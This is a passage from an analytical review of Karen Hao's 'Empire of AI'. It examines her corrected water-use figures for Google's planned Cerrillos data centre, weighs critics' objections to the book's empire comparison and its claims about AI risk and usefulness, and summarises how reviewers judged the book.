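Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. Chile's dictatorship privatised most of the country's water, but Cerrillos kept a public supply, which also helps other areas in emergencies. In 2019, when Chile was nine years into a severe drought, Google applied for environmental approval to build in Cerrillos. Members of MOSACAT, a local water group, read the 347-page filing and found that the site could take 169 litres of drinking water a second.

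The residents also doubted they would get anything in return. Hao says they believed, from reading the documents, that Google's taxes would go to the place where it had registered its offices. They went door to door with flyers until Google sent representatives from California, who spoke only English. The Chilean government later set up round tables where residents, companies and officials could discuss data centres.

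WIRED reported that a court ordered Google to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer, and that Google halted the project in 2024. The planned data centre therefore never drew the water in Hao's calculation. Companies have built or are planning more than a dozen other data centres around Santiago.

### The thousandfold error

Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos. She correctly calculated that the site, at 169 litres a second, would take 5,329,584,000 litres a year, but she divided this by a figure for the population's use that was 1,000 times too small. The municipal water service had supplied that figure in reply to a freedom-of-information request, and had labelled cubic metres as litres.

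| Unit assumed | Residents' use in 2019 | Use per resident per day | Data centre's maximum compared with residents' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres, as in the book | 5,097,946 litres | 0.16 litres | 1,045 times |
| Cubic metres, as corrected | 5,097,946,720 litres | 159 litres | 1.045 times |

Checking the third column would have revealed the error, because nobody can drink, cook and wash with 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water. A figure of 159 litres is ordinary for a Chilean household supply.

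Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, noticed the problem six months after publication. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he correctly guessed that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres. Hao replied under his post that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the water service whether it had mixed up the units, and got no answer. Chilean journalists and organisations then vouched for the numbers, and she printed them.

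This makes the mistake more understandable but also harder to excuse. Hao had suspected the right error and could have confirmed it by dividing by the population, without waiting for a reply. She had also repeated the thousandfold claim in interviews.

After Masley's post, Hao and her collaborator confirmed the error. On December 17, 2025, Hao (2025) published a correction and took full responsibility. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

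### Permitted use and likely use

Masley also objected that 169 litres a second was the most Google would be allowed to draw, and that data centres normally use far less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, were allowed to take about the same amount and used roughly 20% of it. On this basis, he estimated that the Chilean site would use about 22% as much water as the people of Cerrillos, or 3% of what the wider municipal system supplied to some 650,000 people.

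He also makes an arithmetic error. He rounds the likely use to 3.8 million litres a day and says this is 1.767 billion litres a year, but it is about 1.39 billion, or 0.27 times the residents' use. Applying the 20% from Oregon directly gives about 0.21 times, so his broad point still holds.

Hao declined to discount the figure. She argued that scientists have not agreed on a discount for an unbuilt data centre, so choosing one would be speculation. She added that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase for three existing data centres in Aragon, Spain.

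Hao is right that water use at one site in Oregon cannot show how much a site in Chile would have used. But the maximum is also a poor estimate of normal use, and she doesn't say in her corrected sentence that the figure is a maximum. Adding "was seeking permission to" would have solved this. Even the lower estimate is substantial for a single building in a drought.

### Water "consumed" and water "used"

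Hao's second correction concerns a global forecast. She wrote in the book that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, and cited researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure was for water withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates.

The difference is large because the forecast includes the power stations that supply data centres. Many of these stations take in river or lake water for cooling and put most of it back. The same study forecast consumption of 100 billion to 158 billion gallons, so the book's wording overstated consumption about elevenfold. The passage also stressed that data centres often need drinking water, which could lead readers to think all of the water was drinkable, but Masley calculates that only about 3% was.

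The new text says AI could "use" this much "predominantly fresh water", and explains that the total covers both cooling and electricity generation. "Use" is still vaguer than "withdraw", but the passage no longer claims that the water disappears. Hao pointed out to The Intercept that returned water can be warmer or more polluted than before, so withdrawal can still do harm. The corrections apply to the digital and audio editions and the next printing. Masley praised her for making them, though he still disagrees with how she presents some of the issue.

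### What is known about AI's water and energy use

Going into 2026, researchers still disagreed about what to count as AI's water use. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of AI and water, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks the water used by power stations should be left out, since estimates for other industries rarely include it. That water makes up most of the total in the Riverside forecast.

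There is more agreement that location matters. Fengqi You, an energy systems researcher at Cornell, said water use by data centres was not a nationwide crisis in the United States, but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. The book's Iowa example, which involves OpenAI directly, looks large or small depending on the comparison. Microsoft's data centres there consumed about 11.5 million gallons in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. This was 6% of the local district's water, but by Masley's calculation only as much as 14 acres of corn would need.

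OpenAI has disclosed little about its own water use. In 2025, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" of water. A billion such queries would use about 330,000 litres, roughly what 2,100 people in Cerrillos use in a day. WIRED noted that he did not define an average query or say whether the figure included training, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate the company's total.

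According to Hao, Altman wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average power use, at a cost he puts at $10 trillion. OpenAI would need to find the money first. Hao also says he told Congress that the extra power would probably come from natural gas in the short term.

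## How reviewers judged the book

*Empire of AI* was an instant New York Times bestseller, and it continued to win prizes after Hao corrected her water figures. The National Book Critics Circle (2026), an association of American reviewers, gave it the award for nonfiction on March 26, 2026. Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the judging committee, called it "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones". He also endorsed its argument, saying Hao had shown convincingly how altruistic ideas became a quest for dominance that relied on exploited labour.

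The book also won the New York Public Library's 2026 Helen Bernstein Book Award, which goes to nonfiction by working journalists. An 11-person committee read over 100 books to choose the finalists, according to Texas State Library's *2026 NYPL’s Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism Finalists*. Hao's website lists The Economist among the publications that named it a book of the year, even though the magazine's review rejected the comparison in the title.

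### The reporting

Reviewers who disliked Hao's argument still praised her reporting. Transformer found her arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy" but her reporting "exemplary". Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI*, a conservative review of the 2026 paperback, complained of "Woke dialect and dogma" and said Hao was not fair-minded. It also called her environmental criticism one-sided, arguing that no industry has zero impact. Yet it credited her with "significant journalistic legwork" and urged others to follow her. In a New York Times review quoted by Hendrix, the law professor Tim Wu called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley".

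This agreement is better evidence of how much Hao reported than of how accurate she was. Reviewers can't question her unnamed sources, and they rarely check an author's calculations. The Economist, Transformer and Deck all reviewed the book before Masley found the thousandfold water error, and none of them noticed it.

In I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, the technical writer Tom Johnson calls the book "a tremendous piece of journalism and research", but he finds it hard to know how representative its heart-wrenching stories of workers are. He also suspects that once Hao had her empire argument, she arranged the details to strengthen it. Perrigo's reporting partly answers these concerns for the Sama workers by supporting their accounts. Readers have less evidence for judging the stories of Fuentes and Winnie, who got their tasks through online platforms.

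Someone in Johnson's book club replied that a one-sided book is a welcome counterweight when so many others champion AI. That is a good reason to publish the book, but it doesn't make its claims more reliable. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* goes further and praises Hao's "clarity and objectivity", though "objectivity" seems the wrong word for a writer who openly argues a case.

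### Hao's book and Hagey's

Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day, and several reviewers discussed the two books together. *The Optimist* is a biography of Altman that also serves as a short history of twenty years of the technology business. Hao's book is longer, at 496 pages to Hagey's 368, and much of it takes place far from OpenAI's offices.

Transformer preferred Hagey's *The Optimist* for its tighter focus and what it adds about Altman's early career. At Loopt, his first company, senior managers complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. This history makes the events of 2023 less surprising. But Transformer thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially on the scandal over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which Hao treats as another example of Altman's lying.

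The Economist called both Hao's book and Hagey's excellent. It described Hagey's as the "authorised version", though not a hagiography, and thought Hao's lack of access gave her account "more bite". In its view, Hagey explains away some of Altman's behaviour as a dislike of conflict and ordinary Silicon Valley haste.

John Lanchester, in the London Review of Books, gives the best example of the difference between Hagey's book and Hao's. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, once said you could parachute Altman onto an island full of cannibals, come back in five years and find him king. Hagey makes the remark sound like a joke and basically a compliment. In Hao's book, Lanchester writes, it illustrates an ambition so intense and unprincipled that it has "a tinge of sociopathy".

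Hagey and Hao had the same quotation, so they disagree here about Altman's character, not about what happened. Hagey heard Altman's own side, so she is probably more reliable on his motives. But the 2026 testimony has since given more support to Hao's harsher view of his honesty.

### The case for calling it an empire

Deck, who reviewed the book for The Nation, makes the fullest case for the empire argument. He thinks the pursuit of scale links OpenAI to the colonial powers, because a company that bets on ever-larger models has to keep expanding, much as an empire did. Without this shared cause, Hao's comparison would only be a list of resemblances.

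Deck also credits Hao with showing what the academic idea of "data colonialism" means for particular people. In Uruguay, for example, Hao met Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo who had to sue the environment ministry to find out how much water a proposed Google data centre would use. He won in 2023.

Deck has two reservations. He points out that Google, Meta and Amazon were chasing worldwide growth at other people's expense long before OpenAI, and that Hao spends little time on them. He also thinks the empire argument often drops into the background while Hao returns to intrigue in San Francisco. In a Reuters interview, published in the Oman Observer as *Karen explores AI’s role in modern imperialism* (2025), Hao said she moves around so much because she borrowed the structure from the television drama *The Crown*, where every episode, whoever it follows, is about one global system of power.

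The second and more important reservation comes from critics, mentioned by Johnson, who say "AI colonialism" is just digital capitalism. If they are right, Hao's facts still stand, but the word "empire" adds nothing to the profit motive as an explanation. Hao told Scientific American that colonialism is "the fusion of capitalism and ideology", so she would answer that the quest for AGI supplies the ideology. But OpenAI's mission, though perhaps grander, isn't a new kind of mission. Deck notes that earlier technology companies had a lofty one too, which was to connect the world.

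Science News accepts the comparison but finds Hao's remedies "a little rudimentary". Hao's model is an Indigenous-led project in New Zealand that uses AI to help revive the Māori language, partly by building a speech-recognition tool for archive recordings. Johnson objects that OpenAI also began with generous aims and compromised them because it needed money, and that Hao doesn't explain how small projects would compete. This objection is strong if she wants such projects to replace ChatGPT, but much weaker if they only have to serve the people who built them, since a Māori speech recogniser has few rivals.

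### Objections to the argument

Transformer's review contains the most detailed criticism. It says Hao dismisses AGI as absurd because nobody can cleanly define intelligence. Hao gave that reason herself when she told Scientific American that without a scientific consensus on intelligence, AI and AGI are "inherently unmoored concepts". According to the review, she overlooks that most definitions of AGI depend on what a system can do.

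The objection holds, and Hao's own interviews support it. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, as proof that the company is trying to automate people's jobs. If the definition is clear enough to prove that, it can also serve as a goal, even if people would argue about how to measure it.

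Hao makes a better point about the rest of OpenAI's mission, the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Defining AGI by its effects does not clarify that promise, and in a passage that Johnson quotes, Hao traces how its meaning changed. In 2015 it meant sharing research openly. A year later Sutskever was telling his co-founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and by 2024 Altman was describing the promise as giving people AI tools free or at a good price.

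Transformer also says Hao dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they’re on our doorstep". Hao does doubt that the danger is real, and told Scientific American she doesn't believe AI will develop agency of its own. But she also makes a political argument that talk of extinction helps the companies. She told Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment during the Biden administration, he steered them towards rogue systems that did not yet exist. She told Big Think that people who warn of extinction give the companies a justification for keeping tight control of the technology. Lanchester largely agrees with her, calling such warnings a superb marketing tool and a distraction from present harm.

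The danger could be real even if all of this is true of Altman, so Transformer's objection holds here too. Hao's doubts about agency don't settle the matter either, because a system with no will of its own could still do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal. By her own account, Altman had changed tactics by 2025 and was asking senators for light regulation so that America could beat China. He evidently doesn't need fear of rogue AI to resist rules he dislikes. Transformer adds that Hao favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but says almost nothing about the harm they do now, which is an odd omission in a book about present harms.

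The dispute over economic history is closer. Hao cites *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions promise progress but tend "to reverse it for people out of power". Transformer answers that technology has, over time, improved life expectancy, child mortality and living standards in every part of society. This is a correct reply to Hao's general claim, but the gains can take several generations, and the people who lose at the start may never see them. The long-run record also doesn't contradict what Hao told Democracy Now!, that the outcome depends on whether the people in charge choose to build tools that help doctors and teachers or tools meant to replace them.

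Transformer's last objection is that Hao's comparisons with slavery and colonialism are distasteful and risk trivialising both. Its example is her line that the cotton gin "only served to intensify slavery". The objection seems unfair to this line, which is about what a new machine did to people without power and doesn't equate data labelling with slavery. The objection is stronger against the book's title. The Economist also thought Hao went too far in likening AI companies to colonial empires, but gave no reason.

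Hao told Hendrix that she makes the comparison because empires rest on a belief that some people are superior to others. She sees the same belief in an industry that pays researchers millions of dollars and Okinyi about $2 an hour, a difference she calls "purely ideological". That overstates it, because few people can do the researchers' job and rival companies bid for them, which would produce a huge gap even if nobody thought Kenyans inferior. Johnson points out that AI companies, unlike empires, have no armies and are subject to the law. In Cerrillos, residents organised against Google and a court ordered it to reconsider, which colonial subjects could rarely hope for. The worst problem with the comparison is therefore inaccuracy, more than bad taste. Hao herself concedes the point about violence, but coercion was central to how empires worked, so a comparison without it is loose.

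### Has AI become useful enough?

Hao also doubted that the technology had delivered enough to justify its harms. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, an article based on a 2025 interview with her, says the grandest promised benefits had not yet arrived while the harms were growing. That June, she told Democracy Now! that people were losing jobs to AI mainly because executives thought it could replace them, and not necessarily because it could. Ftrain's review, *AI’s Hot, Hot Mess*, shares many of her worries but is more hopeful that the technology will be useful to a great many people.

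Hao's scepticism about what AI can do has not held up well. By December 2026, AI models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Johnson describes a more everyday example in his review. After more than twenty years as a technical writer, he had stopped writing documentation himself and was directing AI systems that wrote it.

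AI's abilities may not translate directly into economic benefit, however, because companies take time to reorganise around a new tool and the gains may go to few people. Lanchester expects AI to widen the gap between those who own capital and those who work for wages. Hao may therefore have been right about the benefits people had seen by 2025, but wrong to treat them as a guide to the technology's worth.

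She also argued that the benefits never required so much computing power. Her favourite example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers won a Nobel Prize for it, and she says they trained it on a "relatively modest" number of chips. AlphaFold shows that some very valuable AI takes little computing power to train, but it cannot write software or prove a theorem. Google also owns DeepMind, so AlphaFold is an awkward example of AI developed outside the companies she calls empires.

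DeepSeek, her other example, has a model that runs on an ordinary laptop, but Lanchester points out that the scale of computing is all-important in training such a model. The strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 came from companies that had kept scaling up, which is good evidence that scaling worked. It doesn't show that these companies needed every data centre they built, or that better methods could not have achieved the same results with less computing.

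These gains in ability are irrelevant to whether the companies obtained their labour and resources fairly. A model's ability to prove theorems doesn't make $1.32 an hour a fair wage for reading descriptions of child abuse, or settle whether Google should have Cerrillos residents' drinking water in a drought. Greater benefits do weaken Hao's complaint that people are enduring real harm for a "speculative possibility". But the people who benefit are often not the ones who were harmed, and a company whose products succeed can more easily afford to pay its data workers properly.
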